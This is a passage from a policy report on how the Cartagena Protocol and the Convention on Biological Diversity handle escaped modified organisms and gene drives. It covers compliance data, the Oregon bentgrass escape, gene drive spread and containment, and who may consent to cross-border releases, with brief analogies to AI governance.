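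| Approved an LMO import for release | 21 | 18 |
| Approved an LMO for food, feed or processing | 33 | 19 |
| Prohibited an LMO import | 3 | 3 |
| Had a release that may have crossed a border unintentionally | 7 | 7 |
| Learned of an illegal movement | 28 | 23 |

Clerical errors explain some of the gap. A few Parties had ticked the wrong box or filed a decision under the wrong heading, and others may have counted approvals unrelated to imports. Such errors cannot explain the gap for Mexico, which reported 86 permits for release into the environment but had published one import decision. The *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2024) records that committee members discussed other reasons, including pressure from interested groups not to publish, poor coordination between ministries and a shortage of staff.

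Article 17 has the worst record. In April 2024, more than twenty years after the Protocol took effect, the Clearing-House held no notifications of unintentional crossings from any country. Of the seven Parties that reported such releases, three said they had always notified the affected states and the Clearing-House, one said it had done so in some cases, and three said they had not.

Parties may have given warnings even though the database is empty. One had told its neighbours through European Union channels. Others were dealing with garden petunias genetically modified to change their colour, which turned up in shops around the world in 2017 and which regulators thought unlikely to harm the environment. But the petunias show a different weakness. The duty to warn begins only when a government knows of a release, so it didn't apply while sellers and customs officers took the petunias for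 ordinary plants and nobody had noticed the modification.

Fifteen Parties reported becoming aware of an unintentional movement into their own territory, twice as many as reported one out of it. Some of the arrivals may have been the same petunias, or may have come from countries outside the treaty.

The situation had improved only a little by June 2026. According to the *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), Parties had again, in many cases, reported illegal or unintentional movements without sharing them through the Clearing-House. Twenty-five Parties had not supplied an address for receiving Article 17 warnings, though they were required to do so by the day they joined. They included Brazil, one of the world's largest growers of modified crops.

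The committee uses mild measures. It sends letters, asks for action plans, holds video calls and helps countries find money. When Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea repeatedly failed to report, the Meeting of the Parties to the Cartagena Protocol issued a formal caution. Belize and Libya then submitted their reports, with funding from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. Papua New Guinea had still not done so by June 2026. After six other countries repeatedly ignored requests for an action plan, the committee decided it had exhausted written communication and would invite them to a video call.

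Such patience is easier to understand given countries' limited resources. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, which tallies the latest national reports, shows that 64 of 149 Parties had all the necessary national measures in place and another 69 had some of them. Of the 136 Parties with qualified biosafety staff, 84 said they had too few.

### The growers who stayed out

The United States, Argentina, Canada and Australia have not joined the Protocol. The first three had about 57% of the world's area of modified crops in 2019, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. American exporters must still obey the import rules of the countries they sell to, so the Protocol affects them indirectly, but its duties on escapes do not apply to them. An early Convention on Biological Diversity document gives an example of how this can affect an importer. In 2005 Japan reported that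 modified maize, which growers in a non-Party had planted by mistake, had probably entered the country, and it had to take steps to keep the maize from being distributed.

The same three countries brought the best-known legal challenge to a precautionary policy on modified crops. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health require governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel found that the European Communities had in practice stopped approving modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003, and that the resulting delays broke this rule. It also found that six European countries had banned products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe.

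The European side had asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account when it interpreted the WTO rules. The panel held that it had to consider only treaties that bind every WTO member, and the countries that brought the complaint were not Parties to the Protocol. A study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that helps develop international law, criticised this reasoning in the same year. Hardly any treaty binds every WTO member, so on the panel's reading, panels would have to consider almost none when interpreting WTO rules.

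The two sets of rules conflict less than the case suggests. Under the Protocol, a product stays out if the government doesn't respond, but a Party is still supposed to decide within 270 days, and a government that decides on time can comply with both. The panel accepted that governments may take a precautionary approach, but it rejected scientific uncertainty as a reason not to decide at all.

The Protocol and WTO rules still differ on refusals based on thin evidence. WTO rules allow such refusals provisionally, if the government seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Article 10(6) of the Protocol requires neither. A state that refused an LMO and did no further research could therefore comply with the Protocol but lose a dispute at the WTO. The Protocol's negotiators left this conflict unresolved. The preamble states that the treaty doesn't change existing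 rights and obligations, but also that it isn't subordinate to other agreements.

### The bentgrass that got away

The American companies Scotts and Monsanto developed a version of creeping bentgrass, a golf course grass, that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2002, growers planted about 160 hectares of it in central Oregon, inside a control district the state had set up to keep it away from other seed fields. Bentgrass has light seeds and wind-borne pollen, and it crosses with wild relatives.

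Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency placed ordinary bentgrass plants nearby to see how far the pollen travelled. Watrud and colleagues (2004) found the resistance gene in seedlings from plants 21 kilometres away, much farther than smaller trials had indicated. A windstorm in 2003 also scattered seed. Scotts took the fields out of production and tried to kill the stray plants, but three years later Zapiola and colleagues (2008) found that 62% of 585 bentgrass plants growing wild in the area were resistant.

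The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. In 2010 glyphosate-resistant bentgrass turned up along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon and neighbouring Idaho, apparently from other seed fields. The department stopped regulating the grass in 2017, after Scotts had agreed not to sell it. By then the grass was established, and it couldn't be killed with glyphosate, one of the more convenient ways to clear weeds near water.

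The United States is not a Party, and the grass is not known to have reached another country, so no duty under the Protocol arose. If a Party had imported the seed for such a trial, the seed would have gone through advance informed agreement, because an open field isn't contained use. An assessor following Annex III would have had to consider wild relatives and persistence. That might have led to a refusal, but an assessor relying on the smaller trials could have approved a buffer zone that was far too narrow.

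A warning under Article 17 would have been less certain. If the field had been 20 kilometres from a border, pollen could clearly have crossed it. But the main victims were farmers and irrigation districts, and a government could have argued that a weed in a canal does not significantly threaten biodiversity.

### Too strict or too weak

Some critics think the Protocol obstructs useful technology. Henry Miller and Gregory Conko argued in *The Protocol's Illusionary Principle* (2000) that precaution places an unreasonable burden of proof on innovators and ignores the harm of doing without their products. They also objected to singling out plants because of how they were produced. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg similarly blamed restrictive European-style regulation for keeping modified crops from African farmers.

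The objection to the definition is a good one. The bentgrass was troublesome because of its resistance, its light seed and its pollen, which readily fertilized other plants, and a conventionally bred grass could have had all three traits. The evidence on obstruction is mixed. In the 2024 review, 21 Parties reported approving imports for release and only three reported prohibiting any. Ethiopia had approved modified cotton for commercial use, and Kenya had approved imports of modified maize and cotton seed for trials. Those figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal or a long wait, and there could be many of them.

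Other critics find the treaty too weak. Aarti Gupta, who studies environmental governance, argued in 2010 that its disclosure rules require little of exporters and leave importers to protect themselves. Her strongest evidence is the "may contain" label, which leaves an importing country to find out for itself what is in the shipment.

The compliance record supports this second group more than the first, at least on escapes. A small ministry can hold up a shipment by not replying to a notification, because the exporter needs its reply, but it can't stop pollen from crossing a border that way. The Protocol has no inspectors to look for escapes, and it relies on the government with the most to lose from reporting an escape to give the first warning.

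## Can a gene drive be contained?

Researchers can probably keep a gene drive inside a laboratory if they combine safeguards that fail in different ways. Once a self-sustaining drive is spreading in a wild population, though, nobody has a proven way to remove it. This is a problem for approval systems like the Cartagena Protocol's, because regulators usually learn about a new organism from small field trials, and even a small trial of a self-sustaining drive may amount to a full release.

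### How a homing drive copies itself

Animals carry most of their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and pass on one of each pair at random. A modified gene on one chromosome of a pair therefore reaches about half of the offspring. A homing drive reaches more than half by copying itself onto the partner chromosome. Most recent designs use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a protein called Cas9 cuts DNA at a location determined by a short molecule called a guide RNA.

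Suppose a mosquito inherits the drive from its mother and an unmodified chromosome from its father. In the cells that will produce its eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the father's chromosome at the spot that matches the drive's position on the mother's. The cell repairs the break using the mother's chromosome as a template, copying the whole drive into the gap. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all of the mosquito's offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in them.

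Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of these chromosomes in the population that carry it. Let c be the copying efficiency, the fraction of unmodified partner chromosomes that the drive converts. If the insects mate at random, a share q² of them have two copies of the drive and a share 2q(1 − q) have one. Those with two copies pass the drive to all of their offspring, and those with one pass it to a fraction (1 + c)/2. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

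q' = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + c·q(1 − q).

For an ordinary gene, c is zero and the frequency doesn't change. If c is 0.95 and the drive starts at 1%, its frequency in the next generation is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1.9%. Over the following eight generations, it rises to 3.7%, 7.2%, 14%, 25%, 42%, 65%, 87% and 98%. Tropical mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year. Starting from one chromosome in a million would add only about 14 generations, provided the drive wasn't lost by chance at the outset.

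### What costs and resistance change

The formula holds only if carriers reproduce as well as other insects, which they often don't. Let f be a carrier's fitness, its rate of reproduction relative to an unmodified insect. A rare drive multiplies by about f(1 + c) each generation, so it spreads if that product is above 1, much as an infection spreads if R is above 1. With c at 0.95, a drive can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by almost half. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of 0.37 to 0.99 for the efficiencies that laboratories had typically reported. Even at the bottom of that range, a drive could spread while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to about 27%.

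Resistance is a bigger obstacle. A cell sometimes joins the cut ends instead of copying from the partner chromosome. This usually leaves a small mutation, so the guide RNA no longer matches the site, and the chromosome and its descendants are immune to the drive. If resistance reduces an insect's fitness less than the drive does, natural selection favours resistance and the drive eventually declines.

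In cage trials, resistance has stopped one gene drive from spreading, while another drive has wiped out whole mosquito populations. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* (Hammond, Galizi and colleagues, 2016) describes drives that disrupt genes females need to reproduce. One of these spread quickly through a caged population for four generations, but over 25 generations resistant mutations accumulated and the drive slowly declined. Kyrou and colleagues (2018) then targeted part of *doublesex*, a gene for sexual development. Most mutations there leave a female sterile, so resistance has little chance to spread. The drive rose from a frequency of 12.5% to reach every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both caged populations died out. In 2021 Hammond and colleagues also eliminated populations within a year in larger cages that imitated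 natural conditions.

Even a large cage holds a tiny fraction of a wild population, so rare mutations have far fewer chances to arise there than in the wild. The *doublesex* trials make it doubtful that resistance will always stop a drive, but they can't show that resistance would never appear in the field.

### How few escapees could start an invasion

Early reports of resistance led some writers to suggest that resistance would keep an escaped drive from spreading far. Noble and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 500 animals mating at random. They assumed that the drive reduced its carriers' fitness by 10% and that every failed copying attempt produced a resistant chromosome. They set the copying efficiency at 50%, lower than most laboratories had measured.

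In this model, releasing ten animals almost guaranteed an invasion. For a malaria mosquito, which has large broods, the equivalent would be a few dozen. After a release of 15 animals, the drive reached an average peak of about 35% before resistance reduced it. The average peak stayed below 10% only if more than half of the gene copies in the population were already resistant. A survey of wild flour beetles had found that about 10% of copies were resistant on average.

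In the model, a drive that eventually dies out can still do lasting damage, because each failed copy leaves a mutated gene behind. At all three simulated efficiencies, the drive and the resistant mutations together permanently altered most of the population.

Isolation did not reliably contain the drive. The researchers split the 500 animals into five groups and let one animal move between groups every two generations on average. A moderately efficient drive released in one group almost always invaded another.

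These simulations leave out local ecology and the possibility that laboratory animals mate poorly with wild ones. They also cover only drives that alter a population. A suppression drive, which aims to shrink the population, may wipe out its hosts before any of them travel. Noble and colleagues think that most laboratory drives would do little ecological harm if they escaped. They worry more about a public backlash that delays the use of drives against malaria.

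### Physical barriers and biosafety levels

Laboratories usually prevent escapes with walls, doors and rules, which biologists grade by biosafety level. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how to resume the genetic experiments they had paused. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to back up physical barriers with biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules with four levels of physical containment, drawing on older practice in laboratories that handled dangerous microbes. Those levels developed into today's biosafety levels.

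| Biosafety level | Typical microbe | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary bench, handwashing |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, safety cabinet for work that may splash or spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Isolated zone, sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply |

The biosafety scale ranks microbes largely by the danger to the people who handle them. By that standard, a fruit fly with a gene drive would belong at level 1 because it can't make anyone ill, even though its escape could alter a whole species. Anyone who copies the scale for AI will also have to choose which danger to rank.

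Insect laboratories have a parallel scale of arthropod containment levels. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) recommended "enhanced Level 2" for mosquitoes with self-sustaining drives, which is equivalent to arthropod level 3 without the precautions against germs. Hammond's mosquitoes in London lived in cubicles at least six doors from the outside, behind two security card checks.

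Staff often cause such barriers to fail. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing after staff worked with a batch they wrongly believed was inactivated, and nine people fell ill. James and colleagues link many breaches to staff who don't follow procedures. They also warn of break-ins by opponents who want to disrupt the research or supporters who want to release the mosquitoes early.

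Escapes are also hard to detect, because traps catch few of the mosquitoes present. The group therefore advises treating even one gene drive mosquito found outside the building as a containment failure, if the species can live there.

### Distance and divided parts

Researchers can add ecological isolation by working where the species can't survive or find a mate. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes studying tropical mosquitoes in temperate countries as fairly safe. Ecological isolation fails if somebody carries live animals elsewhere, and it does little for fruit flies or rats, which live almost everywhere. It also conflicts with the wish to develop malaria tools in the countries that need them. Scientists in Tanzania have now built a gene-drive mosquito, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life*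 (2026), and any that escaped there could find mates.

A split drive builds the safeguard into the animal's DNA. The gene for the guide RNA sits at the target site, and the gene for Cas9 sits elsewhere in the genome. The guide RNA gene copies itself only in animals that also have the Cas9 gene, which spreads no faster than an ordinary gene. After an escape, the two genes tend to separate and the drive gradually stops spreading. The Tanzanian team used this kind of design. Another molecular safeguard is to target an artificial DNA sequence found only in the laboratory strain.

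A split drive could fail if a mutation moved the Cas9 gene next to the guide RNA, creating a complete drive. In *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory*, Akbari, Bellen and colleagues (2015) consider this extremely unlikely but still want a second safeguard. Two of the paper's 27 authors had recently made fruit flies with a highly efficient drive. Only one person had handled the flies, in an insectary fit for mosquitoes that carry human diseases.

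The paper recommends that biosafety authorities assess the risk of escape before any work starts, and that laboratories use at least two stringent forms of confinement whenever possible. It also recommends that, until formal guidelines exist, scientists who want to share a drive send DNA or instructions instead of animals that could spread it.

If a locked insectary and a split drive each fail once in a thousand experiments, both fail together once in a million, provided that nothing causes both failures at once. *Engineered reproductively isolated species drive reversible population replacement* (2021) describes a laboratory at the University of California San Diego that keeps full drives at arthropod containment level 2 and split drives at level 1. A full drive mislabelled there as a split drive would lack the molecular safeguard and also be kept under weaker physical containment.

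### Drives designed to stop

Some gene drives are designed to stop spreading on their own after release. In a daisy-chain drive, element C enables B to copy itself, and B enables A, which carries the useful change, to do the same. Nothing copies C, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. In descendants without C, B stops copying itself and becomes rarer, and later A does too. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) compares the elements to fuel that the drive uses up. A drive with more elements spreads further before it stops.

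The main danger is a genetic rearrangement that lets the elements enable one another's spread in a loop. A drive designed to stop spreading would then keep going.

A threshold-dependent drive spreads only in populations where its frequency is above a certain level. If that threshold is 40%, migrants that bring the drive to 5% in a neighbouring valley won't establish it there, and its operators can remove it from the first valley by releasing enough unmodified animals to push it below 40%. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies drives that can have such thresholds. These drives break a gene that the animal needs and carry a working replacement, so offspring that inherit the broken gene without the drive tend to die. However, the threshold depends partly on how much the drive harms its carriers' survival and reproduction,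 which a laboratory may measure wrongly. Heavy migration could also push a neighbouring population over the threshold.

Researchers are still working on limited drives, for instance in *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (2025). But the features that make these drives safer also make them less useful against malaria. Somebody has to keep releasing the mosquitoes, and in 2018 James and colleagues knew of no modelling that showed a self-limiting design appreciably reducing transmission across sub-Saharan Africa.

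### Why a reversal drive does not restore the original

If a drive did harm, scientists could in principle release a second one that cuts the first and copies a replacement into its place. Researchers have demonstrated such a reversal drive in yeast. Despite its name, a reversal drive doesn't restore the original DNA. Its designers have to alter the replacement sequence so that the first drive can't cut it, and include Cas9 and a guide RNA so that it can spread.

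A second drive released to reverse the first would leave Cas9 in the population, and the US National Academies' *Phased Testing and Scientific Approaches to Reducing Potential Harms of Gene Drives* (2016) warns that Cas9 could go on breaking DNA and cause further problems. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* (2019) points out that correcting one population-wide change this way means making another. The second drive may also fail to eliminate the first, since Vella and colleagues (2017) found in their models that a drive and its countermeasure can persist side by side. Restoring a gene wouldn't undo ecological damage, such as the loss of a predator that fed on the suppressed species.

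Stopping a drive may be easier than reversing it. Taxiarchi and colleagues (2021) worked with caged mosquitoes in which the *doublesex* drive was spreading. They added males carrying a protein that blocks Cas9, and a single release kept the population from collapsing, though the surviving mosquitoes were still genetically modified. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* (2022) also describes "immunizing" drives, which protect a wild population by rewriting the target sequence in advance so that an unwanted drive can't cut it.

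### Esvelt's change of mind

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the lead author of the 2014 paper that first described CRISPR-based gene drives. The paper listed conservation among their possible uses. Three years later, he and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, wrote that including conservation had been "a mistake". New Zealand had announced a plan to eliminate all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and people were discussing gene drives as a cheap way to do it.

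Esvelt and Gemmell accepted that a suppression drive might well clear New Zealand of rats. But this would take several years, during which a few modified rats could stow away on ships or people could move them deliberately. Somebody had already smuggled a virus into New Zealand to kill rabbits, which cost at most about $50 million a year. The motive to smuggle modified rats could be stronger, since rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year. A self-sustaining drive would therefore probably reach rats everywhere, including in countries that had never agreed to it. Esvelt and Gemmell concluded that building one was much like creating a new invasive species.

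They also gave reasons they might be wrong. An unauthorised release might prove popular if it worked, and Eurasia might do quite well without rats. They answered that these possibilities all depend on luck.

Esvelt and Gemmell made an exception for malaria, because there are few good alternatives to a standard gene drive and the affected countries might agree to a release. The main malaria mosquitoes in question also live only in Africa. For conservation, Esvelt and Gemmell recommended drives designed to stay local, such as daisy-chain drives. Esvelt had helped invent those, but he had also helped invent the standard kind, so self-interest doesn't explain his change of mind very well. The argument that people might smuggle the organisms seems the strongest part of the case, since it doesn't depend on any model of how fast drives spread.

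### When a field trial is already a release

Researchers normally test risky organisms in phases, with a chance to stop after each one. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) has four. Phase 1 is laboratory work, and phase 2 uses large outdoor cages or small releases at isolated sites. Phase 3 is a series of open releases to measure the effect on disease, and phase 4 is routine use with continued monitoring. In 2016, the National Academies adapted WHO's earlier version and added a phase 0, in which researchers plan their safeguards and decide what results would justify going on. In a hypothetical example from their report, the organism must cut the target population by more than 60% within a year and cross with related species less than 1% of the time over ten generations.

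Phased testing works well for ordinary modified mosquitoes. The sterile males that Target Malaria released in Burkina Faso left no descendants, so the project could end the experiment by stopping the releases. A self-sustaining drive would keep spreading after the releases stopped. WHO acknowledges that separate phases may be impossible for such drives after phase 1, and expects "a sequence of expanding releases". James and colleagues also describe testing as a continuum, and they treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point.

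The National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive organism, but they wanted laboratory research and controlled field trials to continue (Collins 2018, *Gene drives in our future*). Their report suggested holding trials on islands and using traps or insecticide to end them. Noble and colleagues replied that a drive could spread across borders even from an apparently isolated island. Esvelt and Gemmell doubted that any field trial of a self-sustaining drive could be safe.

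The disagreement matters most for species like rats, where a country wants only a local effect. Malaria mosquitoes are meant to spread across the continent, so the main problem with an early escape would be that it happened too soon and without consent. The risk also has to be weighed against malaria, which killed an estimated 445,000 people in 2016. James and colleagues would allow a first release if there are good reasons to expect the mosquitoes to do no more harm to people than wild ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than existing control methods. Researchers would have to make that case from laboratory results and models, because there would be no field data yet.

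An intermediate step is to release a self-limiting version first. This would give staff and regulators some practice and show how the modified mosquitoes fare outdoors. But it would take time and money while people were dying of malaria, and it would reveal little about the effects of a drive that lasts for decades. The decision may come soon. *Malaria control* (2026), a November explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, described gene-drive research as nearing Africa.

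## Who may consent to an organism that will cross borders by itself?

Only the country that releases the organism has to consent. Its government must assess the risks and may have to warn and consult its neighbours, but no treaty gives a neighbour a clear right to refuse a gene drive that arrives on its own. Governments have debated gene drives under the Convention on Biological Diversity since 2016 and have made progress on how to assess the risks, but they have not settled who decides whether a release can go ahead.

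### A crossing without a shipment

Advance informed agreement, the Cartagena Protocol's approval procedure, applies before the first intentional movement of a living modified organism into a country for release there. A gene drive released in one country can spread to the next through mating and migration, without anyone exporting it.

A lawyer for the neighbouring state could argue that the procedure applies anyway. The Protocol defines a transboundary movement as the movement of an LMO from one Party to another, and someone who releases a drive meant to cover a continent surely intends it to cross borders. But the procedure also assumes an exporter (a person who arranges the export) and a notification that gives the quantity, and nobody can say how many mosquitoes will cross a border over ten years.

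Article 17, the duty to warn, doesn't fit well either. It covers unintentional crossings, which the Parties' working definition limits to organisms that crossed "inadvertently". A gene drive designed to spread may therefore fall outside both the warning rule and the approval rule, because its spread is deliberate but doesn't resemble a shipment. Even if Article 17 applied, a government that had just approved a release would be unlikely to expect the significant harm that triggers a warning.

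General international law fills part of the gap. States must take care not to cause significant harm across a border, which usually means assessing a risky project and consulting the neighbours. The duty to consult doesn't give those neighbours a veto. When France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, which drains towards Spain, an arbitral tribunal held in 1957 that France had to take Spain's interests into account but didn't need its agreement.

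An AI approval rule that covered only exports would have the same gap, since an agent that copies itself to a foreign server has no exporter either.

### Every state, one state or a majority

Requiring consent from every state in the species' range would fit the Protocol's logic most closely, because each state would live with the change and nobody has a proven way to reverse it. But a single refusal would then block the release for everyone. Suppose a gene drive is safe and useful, 30 governments must agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 agree is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

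Letting the releasing state decide alone, which is roughly the present law, has the opposite fault. If the drive is harmful and each of the 30 governments independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 79%. When any one of many actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

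Regional approval by a two-thirds majority does far better on both counts. With the same 5% error rate, the chance of a wrong decision in either direction is less than one in a million if governments err independently. The real chance is much higher, because governments read the same studies, listen to the same allies and tend to make the same mistakes. The stronger objection is about sovereignty. An outvoted country would get a permanent change to its wildlife that it had expressly refused, which is hard to call consent. The Protocol lets its Parties make regional agreements that don't lower its level of protection, but these bind only the states that join them.

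The last option is a moratorium on all releases. Its supporters point out that a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, probably can't be reversed. They also want rules on consent and compensation to exist before anyone needs them. The main objection is that a moratorium could stop researchers from gathering the field evidence needed to decide whether to lift it. It might also be very hard to end, because lifting it would take a consensus of the Convention's Parties, and any one of them could object. In 2000 the Parties recommended against field tests of "terminator" seeds, which grow into plants with sterile seed, until there was enough scientific evidence, and that recommendation still stands.

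The first of these answers would be even harder to apply to AI. Ecologists can roughly map where a mosquito lives, but a program that can copy itself over the internet could reach almost any country, so nearly every state would hold a veto.

### What a veto costs

Refusing a gene drive against malaria also harms people. According to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, WHO estimated that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa accounted for 95% of the burden. Children under five made up about three-quarters of the deaths in the region.

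That comes to about 580,000 African deaths a year. If a drive had a one-in-four chance of working, and would then cut those deaths by a fifth, each year of delay would lead to an average of 580,000 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 29,000, more deaths. Both guesses are only illustrations, and the calculation leaves out any harm the drive might do. It also applies only to a drive that is otherwise ready for use, because talks between governments during the laboratory work would not delay its release.

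Fredros Okumu, the mosquito biologist who wrote the article, argues that African countries should test the technology themselves instead of dismissing it because of rumours. Okumu bases this largely on the failings of current tools. Mosquitoes are surviving insecticides, malaria parasites are becoming less sensitive to the main drugs, and an invasive Asian mosquito is spreading the disease in African cities. Malaria cases in Ethiopia rose by 2.9 million between 2023 and 2024.

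Opponents of a gene drive can use some of the same evidence to argue that better-funded nets, drugs and vaccines might prevent many malaria deaths without crossing borders or needing another country's consent. Malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion. The shortfall is a strong argument for more funding but a weaker one for a veto, because refusing a drive does nothing to fund a neighbour's nets.

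The deaths don't settle who should decide, either. If they justified overriding one country's refusal, they would justify overriding any refusal, and there would be no point in asking for consent. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that refusing is the safe choice, as the Protocol in effect does when a ministry fails to reply to an exporter.

### From a call for a moratorium to voluntary guidance

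In December 2016 more than 160 civil society groups called for a moratorium on gene drives at the Convention's conference in Cancún, Mexico. The Parties urged caution but did not agree to a moratorium. They also noted an expert group's conclusion that the organisms then being made through synthetic biology, a loose term for redesigning living things, were similar to the LMOs the Protocol already covers. The Convention's bodies discuss gene drives partly under synthetic biology, so supporters of gene drive research could take this conclusion to mean that the existing rules were enough.

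The campaigners tried again at Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018, and African governments were among those who resisted a ban. The compromise, Decision 14/19, is still the Parties' most important statement on the subject. In it they called on governments to apply a precautionary approach and to consider releasing a gene drive organism, even as an experiment, only under three conditions:

- Scientists have carried out a sound risk assessment of that particular case.
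- Measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected is "sought or obtained".

Both sides were able to welcome the decision because its third condition is so loosely worded. A government that asked a village for consent and was refused would still have "sought" it. "Approval and involvement" can also take the place of consent, and the whole condition is subject to national circumstances and law. The Parties also didn't say how to count a community's answer. Unlike a patient declining a drug trial, a household can't opt out of a mosquito release that its neighbours have accepted.

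None of the three conditions requires neighbouring states to agree. Communities across a border might count as "potentially affected", since the wording doesn't limit the condition to one country. But it's unclear how a government would ask them, or which country's law would apply.

After 2018 the Parties concentrated on risk assessment, but progress was slow. According to a history kept by the Convention on Biological Diversity, they agreed in 2018 to consider at their next meeting whether gene drives needed their own guidance. At that meeting, in 2022, they decided that such guidance was needed and asked for a particular focus on mosquitoes. An expert group finished the text in early 2024.

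The guidance follows a method called problem formulation. Assessors start with something people want to protect, such as a species of bat, and set out each step by which the drive might harm it. For example, the drive might remove a mosquito the bats eat, leaving them too little food and reducing their numbers. Assessors then look for evidence on each step. If the bats hardly ever eat that mosquito, assessors can drop this route to harm. The method keeps an assessment finite and lets critics see where they disagree with it. But assessors can't examine a route they haven't thought of, and this weakness is more serious when the organism can't be recalled.

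In Decision CP-11/7 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Risk assessment and risk management*, 2024), the Parties welcomed the guidance and invited governments to use it. They called for decision-makers to consider traditional knowledge, asked users to report whether the guidance had helped, and set up a new expert group to consider which topics, if any, needed guidance next. All of this is voluntary, and although it may well lead to better assessments, a government can follow the guidance in full without consulting its neighbours.

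### Are the rules getting weaker?

*The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) argues that the Convention is retreating from regulating biotechnology. Tsioumani and Rabitz examined decisions from the 2022 and 2024 conferences on synthetic biology, the risk assessment of LMOs, and payment for the use of genetic data. They see a shift towards weaker rules and institutions in all three areas. Between 2000 and 2010, by contrast, governments concluded three binding protocols under the Convention.

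The argument uses a standard scheme that rates how "legalized" rules are by whether they bind, how precise they are, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. The genetic data decision does poorly on at least the first two. Companies that profit from such data are supposed to pay into a fund, but governments are invited, not required, to encourage them to do so, and the rates and the list of industries are only indicative. Tsioumani and Rabitz attribute the trend mainly to changing coalitions among governments, which they trace to shifts in who profits from biotechnology.

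Supporters of case-by-case assessment see the same period as progress, because the Parties had no guidance specific to gene drives before 2024 and now have some. *CBD SBSTTA-28*, an account of talks held in mid-2026 by the research project Target Malaria, describes delegates repeatedly defending evidence-driven decisions. Supporters of this approach think a general rule would be a mistake, because a drive against one mosquito species in Africa has little in common with a drive against rats everywhere.

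The two views conflict less than they seem to, at least on gene drives. The Protocol already obliges its Parties to carry out risk assessments, and the guidance makes that duty more precise, which is a gain on the scheme's own terms. Decision 14/19 wasn't binding either, so the Parties didn't replace a binding rule with a non-binding one. They recalled that decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024) and emphasised precaution again.

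The evidence of decline is stronger for institutions. In 2018 the Parties agreed that new developments needed broad and regular monitoring. The Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, reported that the 2024 decision did not explicitly continue the process set up for this, though an expert group would continue some of the assessment on a smaller scale. Monitoring is needed to detect when guidance written for today's mosquitoes has become outdated.

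### The road to Yerevan

The next round began in October 2025, when the Convention's scientific advisory body met in Panama and considered whether to write more guidance on LMOs. Lim (2025), in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, reported for the Third World Network that a small minority of Parties had blocked progress. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a neutral record of such meetings, also listed this as a subject on which views diverged.

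Synthetic biology was as contentious when delegates met in Nairobi from late July 2026. The main proposal was an action plan to help countries, especially developing ones, build skills and share technology. Critics at the Third World Network wanted the plan accompanied by assessment, done in consultation with indigenous peoples and local communities and with their free, prior and informed consent. Target Malaria reported continuing disagreement over precaution, monitoring and governance.

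The Convention on Biological Diversity's advisers sent a draft to the October conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in which even a plan for the expert group to meet in person was in square brackets, meaning negotiators hadn't agreed on the wording. The group's members also said it was unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026).

The Parties adopted decisions on both subjects at Yerevan. The CBD Secretariat's closing announcement lists the decisions but gives no details of how the Parties settled the disputes over precaution and monitoring. Neither decision could have given neighbouring states a treaty right to refuse a gene drive, because that would take an amendment to the Protocol or a new agreement, and each state would have to accept it. The next full conference is in Ecuador in 2028.

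### The 2025 conservation votes

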